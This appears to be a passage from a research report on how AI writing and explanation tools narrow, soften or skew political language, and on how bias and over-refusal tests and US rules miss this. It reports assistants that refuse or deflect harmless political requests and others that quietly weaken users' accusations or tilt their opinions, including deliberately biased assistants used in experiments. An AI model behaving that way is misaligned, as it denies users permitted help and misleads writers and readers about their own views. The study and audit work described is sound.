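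Atheism was the clearest exception. The models wrote favourably about it but tended to shift other people's posts against it when rewriting them. Many of the tweets labelled "against" atheism were Bible verses or prayers, and making a prayer more engaging may make it more devout. For example, Gemma 3 27B added a request for prayers to a person's nervous joke about becoming a vicar. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because posts by atheists shifted too. Gemma 3 12B rewrote a tweet asserting that Jesus was never real as a reflection on how his story "continues to inspire".

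Instructions also changed the biases. When the researchers added political viewpoints to Gemma's standing instruction, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. A product's maker could therefore change the direction of the edits by adding a sentence that users never see.

### Separating narrowing from direction

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an edit with a simple formula, which is useful because it keeps narrowing and directional bias apart:

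*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

Here *x* is the opinion in the draft, from 0 to 1, and *f*(*x*) is the opinion in the edited text. The assistant's neutral point, *ν* (nu), is the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The share of the writer's own opinion that the edit keeps is *m*, which is between 0 and 1.

Any two drafts end up closer together, because the distance between them shrinks to *m* times what it was. That is narrowing, and it depends only on *m*. Whether the average moves depends on *ν*. Suppose one writer starts at 0.2 and another at 0.8:

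| Edit | First writer | Second writer | Average | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *m* = 0.9, *ν* = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| *m* = 0.9, *ν* = 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both edits narrow the range by a tenth, but only the one in the last row favours a side. An auditor who checked only the average would miss the narrowing in the middle row.

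The formula cannot describe an assistant that shifts everybody equally without bringing them closer together, because nothing changes when *m* is 1. It also cannot describe the British paragraphs, which seemed more extreme after editing, because that would require an *m* above 1, at least for how strongly people appeared to hold their views. Real edits may narrow one feature of a text and exaggerate another, so an auditor would have to estimate *m* and *ν* for each feature.

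### One edit or many

Even a small shift of two or three points on a hundred-point scale could grow if people read one another's edited posts and adjust their opinions. To study this, the researchers adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The weight on the starting opinion is called stubbornness, written *λ*.

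Take a constructed case in which all users are alike. Everyone starts at 0.4, slightly against some proposal, and has a stubbornness of 0.3. The assistant edits every post, with *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.7. One edit moves the opinion that a post expresses to

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.43

Readers see 0.43, so their own opinions rise a little. They then write posts that reflect their new opinions, and the assistant shifts those posts too.

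| Round | Users' own opinion | Opinion in their edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 0.468 |
| Settled | 0.457 | 0.481 |

The process settles when another round changes nothing:

*x* = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.07), so *x* = 0.169 / 0.37 ≈ 0.457

Without the assistant, everyone would have stayed at 0.4. With it, their opinion moved by 0.057, about 1.9 times the 0.03 that a single edit added to a post. Since everyone began with the same opinion, there was no range of opinions to narrow, and the whole effect comes from the direction of the edits.

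In a population like this one, the bias grows beyond the effect of a single edit only if *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*. With a stubbornness of 0.5, opinions would settle at about 0.427, a shift of slightly less than 0.03. People who hold firm views on abortion may be closer to that case than to the first.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on the connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, with an editing pattern estimated from Gemma's rewrites. For abortion, with 60 per cent of users adopting the assistant, the long-run shift was as much as 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. This ratio can be large simply because one edit has very little effect. The connections were real, but the researchers invented the users' opinions and stubbornness, and assumed that adopters put every post through the assistant. Nobody has observed this growth on a real platform. LinkedIn, their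 main example of a site with a button for improving posts, has since withdrawn the feature.

### One instruction on X

Platforms also use AI to explain posts to readers, which can introduce bias after the writer has finished. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the company's model, Grok, to add context to a post. X has published Grok's instructions for this feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it and remove the instructions one at a time.

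Grok 4.1 Fast explained 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. It explained each post five times and made three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as favouring abortion, opposing it or neither. For the posts that supported abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims took the post's side and 10 per cent took the other side. For the posts that opposed abortion rights, more than half took the post's side and 4 per cent took the other side.

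After adjusting for repeated explanations of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back up an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights (95 per cent interval, 9 to 38). They traced most of the gap to one guideline, which asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for unapologetically frank, and is most popular on the right.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by 20 points (interval, 11 to 28). Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

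This is much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between companies, because the model and the posts stayed the same. It doesn't show that X intended the result or that Grok's claims were false. In the classifier's examples, a statement about the safety of modern abortions counted as favouring abortion, so an accurate fact can count towards either side. The test also covers only one topic, with posts from 2016.

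Gemma's edits favoured abortion rights, while Grok's explanations favoured the opposing side. An auditor therefore can't assume that all AI products lean the same way on a topic, even if most of the models behind them do.

### Suggestions and the writer's own beliefs

In the model of social influence, people's opinions change only through what they read from others. An assistant might also change the mind of the person using it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with 1,506 people who wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good or that it is bad.

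Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's side. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said co-writing feels to people like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid".

An experiment that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 covered a larger set of issues. Participants answered survey questions on topics including the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some saw automatic suggestions that favoured one side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that these participants' attitudes shifted towards that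 side even if they used none of the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments and affected people of all political leanings.

The researchers designed these assistants to be biased, and ordinary assistants steer writers less strongly. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 tended to follow a writer who argued strongly for the opposite view, so Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second hidden instruction to keep it arguing its assigned side. The experiments also concern suggestions made while a person is still writing. Tenants who have already written "stealing" have settled on an accusation, and may be less open to influence than somebody halfway through a sentence. Testing whether a softened rewrite makes its author feel less aggrieved would require a separate experiment that records people's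 opinions before and after they read the edit.

### The case for softening

Some softening may improve political conversation. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 people discussed gun regulation online, each paired with someone who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 occasionally suggested ways for one person to rephrase a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged their right to hold it or made the message more polite. The sender could choose any of three versions, edit one or send the original.

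People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The rephrasing made participants feel more respected and understood, and more willing to respect opponents' views, especially when their partner was the one with the assistant. The researchers hoped to improve conversations without changing views on gun policy, and those views did not systematically change.

They also checked whether the rephrased messages had drifted to other subjects, and found no difference. But the check sorted messages into broad topics, such as school safety and background checks, so it could not detect a change from "gun grabbers" to "supporters of regulation". The rephrasing could still have suppressed a good deal of political vocabulary. That may be acceptable in a private conversation, where the aim is to be heard by one opponent.

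Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in 2024, helps groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and a model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by treating those rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

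A system that searches for statements everyone can accept, such as the Habermas Machine, may produce bland ones. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* cites an objection by the scholar Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not argue that discussion should be organised to produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues also worry that people cannot easily see how the models turned their opinions into a statement, which could make the statement less legitimate. Unlike a rewrite that replaces an angry flyer, the Habermas Machine leaves each member's own text unchanged, so a tenant's angry paragraph stays on record beside the group statement.

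A campaigner may also simply want to win. In another experiment for *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 7,996 people read political paragraphs, and the AI-assisted ones shifted their opinions by 1.4 points more than the human ones did. Only the paragraphs that the model had changed a lot were more persuasive than the originals. A tenants' group that cares more about the mayor's policy than about its own wording could reasonably accept heavy rewriting.

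But when a rewrite removes anger, readers lose information. Chen and Chen simulated a program that ranks messages by hostility, as a moderator's software might, after half of the senders had polished their messages with Llama 3.1. The program found 73 per cent of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided, but 6 per cent of those who had polished their messages. Hostility is not the same as grievance, but a council that sorts its letters by urgency could make a similar mistake and overlook the tenants who worked hardest on their tone.

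### When consent and notice matter

Participants in the gun conversations saw their own words beside the alternatives and chose between them. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, this is much closer to authority than to manipulation. If tenants see "stealing" next to "concerns" and pick "concerns", they have edited their own flyer on the assistant's advice.

Approving a finished text is weaker consent, because writers may approve changes they say they would dislike. The British writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. The paragraphs they approved made their writing clearer but also made them seem more extreme. When asked how acceptable each effect would be in an assistant, they rated clearer writing at 81 out of 100 and seeming more extreme at 35.

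A general warning did not help. When the same researchers told a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited no more often and liked the model's version just as much. Warnings also failed in the 2026 experiment on automatic suggestions, whether participants saw them before or after writing. Warnings have worked better in other studies. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who learned that an AI could be wrong copied fewer of its mistakes in a classification task, although in one of the three experiments the warning helped only once they were working without the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a chatbot less persuasive in conversation when they thought it was politically biased.

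A classification task has right answers that a cautious person can check, but a writer who is told that "AI tends to exaggerate" still doesn't know which phrase to distrust. A notice that named the change, such as "replaced 'stealing' with 'concerns'", would give the tenants a specific edit to accept or reject. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

Companies could instead reduce the distortion before the user sees the text. In the British research, telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not reliably work. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to distort the position least cut the exaggeration by more than half, but it also made the paragraphs seem less clear and confident. Writers preferred the model's version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, so a company that trains its assistant on what users like has a reason to leave the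 exaggeration in.

Writers' approval of the edits doesn't protect readers from their effect. In the worked case, opinions settle near 0.457 whether or not the users approved every edit, because readers take the posts at face value. A label might make readers more careful. The EU's AI Act requires one on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that this requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Tenants who check their flyer and put their name to it would probably be exempt.

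Even a reader who knows that a text was edited may be unable to recover what the editing removed. Chen and Chen told a language model that the messages it was reading had been polished, and asked it to judge how the original writer felt. The model recovered only 6 per cent of the lost information about hostility. The mayor would learn from a label on the tenants' flyer that an assistant had helped to write it, but not which word "concerns" had replaced.

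## What do tests of political bias and over-refusal miss?

Existing tests of political bias and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were not designed to detect a narrowing of political vocabulary. Bias tests usually compare how a model treats two sides, so they miss restrictions that affect both sides equally. Over-refusal tests do count refusals that affect both sides, but few of their requests are political, and they don't count cases where the assistant writes a flyer but removes its accusation.

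### Equal losses

Suppose an auditor sends three assistants 1,000 requests for campaign material from the left and 1,000 matching requests from the right.

| Assistant | Refused, left | Refused, right | Gap | Refused in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 points | 0 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 0 points | 600 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 4 points | 80 |

A test that measures only the gap ranks A and B equally and C below them, but B refuses more than seven times as many requests as C. Even people on the right, whom C refuses more often, would get five times as many refusals from B as from C.

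The same arithmetic applies to words. If each side's drafts contain 1,000 strong terms, such as "stealing" or "wage theft", and the assistant removes 400 from each side, both sides have a retention rate of 60 per cent and the gap is again zero.

Scoring each pair of requests separately catches some of these cases. If B refuses at random, it will answer one request and refuse the other in about 420 of the 1,000 pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42), which a grader who reads the pairs will notice. But if B refuses both requests in 300 pairs and answers both in the other 700, it treats the two requests in every pair alike. This is more likely when a model avoids whole subjects, so a paired test is worst at detecting topic-level suppression unless the grader also marks down double refusals.

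B's behaviour is defensible. A print shop may turn away all political work to stay out of arguments, and some people would prefer an assistant that did the same. That policy treats everyone equally, but neither the tenants nor the homeowners get a flyer.

### From questionnaires to writing tasks

Many early studies gave models political questionnaires, often the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the model on a left–right scale and an authoritarian–libertarian one.

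Röttger and colleagues criticised this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Most studies had forced models to pick one of the four answers, for example by telling them that they had to choose. When the researchers stopped forcing a choice, the models' answers changed substantially. The answers also changed with the way a choice was forced, with small rewordings of the statements, and when the models could answer in their own words. A score that depends so much on the format is a poor predictor of what a model will write when someone asks for a speech.

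Forced choice has a further drawback for measuring narrowing, because it removes refusals and evasions before anyone can count them. A model could agree with a statement in favour of tenants' rights but refuse to write the tenants' flyer, or leave out the rent strike, and its position on the compass would stay the same.

Researchers then tested models on writing that people actually request. IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2025, combines about 3,900 templates from real conversations, such as a request for a blog post, with 212 political issues. Each issue is worded neutrally, favourably and unfavourably, which makes about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers found that models often leaned towards one side of an issue, and different models leaned in very similar ways. On a subset of US issues, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

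IssueBench is much closer to ordinary use, but it scores the stance of the finished text. Two essays can oppose an employer equally firmly even if one uses the term "wage theft" and the other uses "payroll errors". Its prompts also request new texts, so it cannot measure what a model removes from a user's existing text.

In another kind of study, people rate how slanted the answers seem. Harrison (2025) describes one by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' discussion of contentious topics. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. Perceived slant matters to a company that wants customers from both parties, but readers' ratings cannot reflect omissions that the readers don't know about.

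### How developers score their own models

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) also objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use. OpenAI's own test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. One charged question begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

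A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

| What the grader penalises | What could still be lost |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes | A phrase that the model replaces without comment |
| Amplifying the user's political stance with charged language | Strong language that the model weakens |
| Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Opinions the user asked the model to express |
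| Emphasising one legitimate perspective or omitting others | An option that the model omits for every side |
| Refusing a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's rules | A refusal that the rules allow |

This design covers more than a comparison of two sides would, because a model that refused 30 per cent of questions from each side would still lose points if the grader found the refusals unjustified. The fourth item also penalises some omissions. The second item penalises a model for making language stronger, but no item explicitly penalises it for making the user's language weaker.

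That imbalance is reasonable for the answers OpenAI tested, where the wording is the model's own. Few people would want an assistant to answer the question about an invasion by asserting that there is one. But the same standard would be a poor one for editing, where the charged words are the user's. OpenAI says it built the evaluation to train models as well as test them, so a model might learn to avoid charged language when it edits too. Nobody appears to have tested this, though it would be fairly easy to compare rewrites from before and after the training.

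On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is very biased, the older models scored at worst 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard, scored above zero. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, up to a tenth of the political responses could still show bias. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

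Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether both answers engaged with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. It separately recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

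| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-5, which had no standing instructions, while the Claude models had instructions from Anthropic, including some to behave in ways that the test rewards. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

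Anthropic publishes refusal rates separately, so a careful reader would notice if a model refused 30 per cent of requests. The headline even-handedness score is less informative about refusals. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 are one point apart, although Grok 4 hardly ever refused and Claude Opus 4.1 refused one request in twenty. Refusals can also explain at most about half of Llama 4's low score. Even if each of its refusals had fallen in a different pair, they would have affected 18 per cent of the pairs, and the grader marked down 34 per cent.

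The column for opposing views is harder to interpret because, depending on the task, a higher figure can mean that a model gives more thoughtful answers or that it follows instructions less closely. An answer about the evidence for gun control should probably mention the other side, but doing so in a persuasive essay may weaken the argument the user asked for.

Whether a test catches a deflection depends on the grader. For the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude, as grader, failed because one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across the six models, but a correlation can be high even when one grader is consistently more lenient, so it does not show how many deflections passed. A pair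 of equally empty answers would be even harder to catch, because the two answers are similar in depth.

Neither company describes a test of editing. Anthropic lists seven kinds of task, and none starts from a user's own draft. Yet some of Anthropic's aims could affect drafts. It wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. That is sensible in an explanation of inheritance tax, but it would take "death tax" out of a campaigner's leaflet. The character traits Anthropic has used in training since early 2024 include a commitment not to produce rhetoric that could be "used for political ads or propaganda". A model that took this literally might decline both the tenants' flyer and the homeowners'. Other aims favor helping, including one that Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Developers who build on Claude may also set different standards.

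Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers mainly US politics, uses one request and one response at a time, and gives every topic equal weight. It published the prompts and the grader's instructions so that others could rerun or change the test. An outside auditor could reuse the paired prompts and also count how many of the accusations and demands in each request remain in the answer.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

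Over-refusal benchmarks avoid the problem of symmetry because they count every refusal, whoever makes the request, but they test caution about danger. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One well-known prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Some prompts touch on politics, since the ten types include questions about historical events and public figures, but no type is dedicated to campaigning or criticism of a government.

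*OR-Bench* (2024) is far larger, with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not, including about 1,000 that are especially hard for models. It sorts them into ten categories, such as violence, privacy, deception and hate. *FalseReject* (2025) followed with 16,000 prompts in 44 safety-related categories. A political flyer could fall under "hate" or "deception" in such a scheme, but politics is not a category, so the overall score reveals very little about how a model handles political requests, and a model that refused every request for a protest flyer could still do well on all three benchmarks.

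Companies also separate over-refusal from political bias when they report results. A later system card from Anthropic, the technical report that accompanies a new model, covers benign requests under harmlessness and political even-handedness under bias. A harmless political request that the model refuses equally for both sides might not stand out under either heading.

XSTest distinguishes full from partial refusals, which helps with answers in which the assistant declines but still offers something. It helps less with deflections, which may contain no sign of refusal.

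Such responses may become more common as companies train models to refuse less. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5. The older approach trained models to comply or refuse depending on whether the request was acceptable. The newer training evaluates the response instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, which may mean giving general information and leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI aimed to handle requests that could serve good or bad purposes, such as questions about biology or computer security, where a partial answer is often better for the user than a refusal.

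The change makes refusal counts harder to compare over time. In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends 100 harmless political requests to an older and a newer model.

| Response | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 70 | 60 |
| Partial answer | 0 | 35 |
| Refusal | 30 | 5 |

The refusal rate falls from 30 to 5 per cent, which would count as a large improvement on an over-refusal benchmark. Out of every 100 people, 25 more get something useful, but 10 fewer get everything they asked for. Whether users are better off depends on what the partial answers leave out and whether those omissions are disclosed.

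GPT-5 gave Dai and colleagues summaries and cut versions instead of full articles, which fits this pattern but does not show that safe completions caused it. An auditor comparing GPT-5 with an older model should count full answers, partial answers and deflections as well as refusals.

### A benchmark with a question about softening

One recent benchmark, *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), does score softened language. It tested how models explain parties' positions to voters, using material from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Each model received a passage setting out a party's position on an issue and had to describe that position in its own words. In other conditions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one, mixed it in with irrelevant ones, or replaced it with a distant opponent's position.

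Three other models judged each answer by majority vote, scoring its faithfulness to the passage, its impartiality, and whether its confidence matched the evidence. The impartiality score combines five questions, including whether the answer softens the party's rhetoric, which the researchers call "sanitization". Answers scored lowest on that question, yet the average impartiality score in the German test was 98 per cent.

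An average of five equally weighted questions can hide a weak result on one of them. If a model passed the other four every time and softened the rhetoric in one answer out of ten, it would score 98 per cent for impartiality. The effect on the overall index is smaller still, because impartiality is only one of its three parts. A model that softened every party's language in every answer but made no other mistake would score 80 per cent for impartiality and about 93 per cent overall. That is higher than the 91.8 per cent scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three models in the German test.

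The softening varied by party. The largest differences involved the AfD, on the far right, and Die Linke, on the left, while the centre-left SPD lost least when its name was attached. A comparison of left with right could miss this pattern because losses at the two ends would partly cancel out. Peters and colleagues suggest that models shift political language towards a neutral register, so parties that start further from it lose more. If so, the models would disadvantage the people who speak most sharply on either side.

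Party names account for part of the effect. When the researchers replaced them with labels such as "Party A" and left the passages otherwise unchanged, GPT-5.4 softened the German passages less, and the AfD's results improved most. This matched comparison suggests that the softening depends on who is speaking as well as on the words. In the Dutch test, the German pattern appeared only when the models answered in English, and at about half the strength.

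We can be less confident in the absolute rates of softening. No human checked the judges' verdicts, and the three judges agreed much less on softening than on the other four questions about impartiality. Another language model had also rewritten the parties' passages to a standard length and, as the researchers acknowledge, made them longer and more intense. A model that toned a passage down could therefore have brought it closer to the party's original text. For these reasons, Peters and colleagues interpret only differences between parties and conditions. An auditor could remove this doubt by using the original texts and having people from each party judge the results.

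### What US authorities ask for

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and an acknowledgement of uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

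The order argues that people will rely on AI for information, so hidden agendas could distort what they learn. One of its examples is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls one of the most destructive ideologies. The order is about government purchasing, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work.

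It did not say how to measure neutrality. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that, three months later, it was still unclear how companies could comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance on 11 December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

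An agency that wants more information can ask for the results of bias tests, such as OMB's example of prompt pairs on political topics. It can also ask about standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes a vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Information about filters could reveal a blocked subject that a paired test would miss. But these requests are optional, and a vendor whose model declined all political writing could plausibly satisfy the neutrality principle. The truth-seeking principle would not rule out these refusals either, because a request for a flyer is not a question of fact.

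Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the goal of unbiased systems but criticizes how the government is pursuing it. Vendors evaluate themselves, and they can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", even though most large developers already had contracts. Users' complaints typically go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Hickok also accuses the administration of tolerating bias in xAI's Grok. Some of the looseness comes from the order, which directed OMB to avoid over-prescription, allow for technical limits and let vendors take different approaches.

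The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover much more than government purchasing. *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 7 July, would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. Both commissioners voted for it, and the public could comment until 31 July. At the end of August, the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date.

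The FTC (2026) argues that companies have led customers to expect objectivity and accuracy, so a company that distorts answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim may be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says ordinary mistakes caused by the technology would not count as deception, though misleading customers about how often they happen might. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service might not be enough. The FTC also says in its proposal that federal law may override state laws that would require such distortion. Its main example is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which it thinks could push developers to alter their models' output.

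The case for the proposal is strongest where users cannot see what a company has done. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington research institute, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical information. Arnold & Porter says some companies may also welcome a federal argument against differing state rules.

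Groups that often disagree with each other opposed the FTC's proposal. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). In a joint comment, three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), argue that the First Amendment protects developers' design choices, the resulting output and users' right to receive it. They call the proposal a viewpoint-based restraint and say its disclosure route would compel companies to speak. They do not oppose all disclosure, and they suggest other transparency measures that courts would be more likely to uphold. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reported similar complaints when the comment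 period closed.

Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the proposal doesn't define terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives", and the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Calvert adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the Oversight Board's measurements of refusals to criticise governments.

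The FTC's theory could cover losses that fall equally on both sides, because it is based on comparing the output with what the user asked for. If a company secretly designs its assistant to calm political language, tenants and homeowners who ask for a spelling check both get changes they did not request. The FTC would still have to show that the aim was ideological and that customers would not have expected it. The proposal targets deliberate steering, so it probably would not cover a mild style that the model picked up by accident.

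Such a rule might also make narrowing worse. A company that fears an accusation of bias can reduce the difference between two answers by improving the weaker one or weakening the stronger one. Weakening is often easier, and both score equally on a paired test unless it also measures helpfulness, as Phan and colleagues recommended. An agency could discourage weakening by asking vendors for the refusal rate on each side and the share of accusations and demands that remain after an edit, along with the even-handedness score.

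## What would a sound audit look like, and what could it not show?

Before sending the assistant any requests, a careful auditor writes down which topics, words and instructions the study will cover and which comparison will count as the main result. Otherwise, with four kinds of response, dozens of topics and several models to compare, the auditor will almost certainly find a striking gap somewhere and can then pick a theory to fit it.

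For flyers like the tenants', the main hypothesis could be that the assistant keeps accusations against officials less often than human editors do when both have to correct only the grammar. If the true rates were 80 per cent for the assistant and 90 per cent for the editors, the auditor would need about 200 drafts edited by each to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result.

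### Choosing and scoring the requests

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) lists, for each US party, 1,000 two-word phrases that its members use in Congress far more than their opponents do. An audit could take candidate terms from these lists, but someone would still have to work out which phrases are rival names for the same thing, because some, such as "southern border" and "gun violence", name different topics.

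People could donate past requests and unedited drafts, with names removed, to use as test tasks, and the auditor could make a matched version of each. The auditor would then send each request to the assistant many times over several weeks. Ruling out a refusal rate above 1 per cent takes 300 trials without a refusal, so a small team may do better with thirty topics than with four hundred.

Raters score the four kinds of response separately, each against its own comparison:

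| Response | What raters record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines the task | The matched request |
| Deflection | The assistant does a different task | The matched request |
| Omission | Items missing from a list of facts or options that the auditor wrote in advance | Answers from knowledgeable people under the same word limit |
| Softening edit | Accusations, demands and contested terms that are missing or weaker | Human editors with the same instruction |

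One response can belong in two rows, as when a flyer drops the rent strike and also turns "stealing" into "concerns".

### The app and the programming interface

Most studies query models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, but most people use an app or a website, which may add hidden instructions, filters, memory and web search. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health questions, notes that companies don't document all of these additions, so researchers cannot fully reproduce the app through the API.

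*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, with memory switched off. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave slightly more consistent results. Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher through the API on a test of whether models simply side with the user in a personal dispute. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse in the app.

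The researchers then added publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests. The average size of the gap in scores fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. None of the benchmarks measured political refusals or edits, and the researchers could not confirm that each app and API ran exactly the same model. But an auditor can no longer assume that API results apply to the app.

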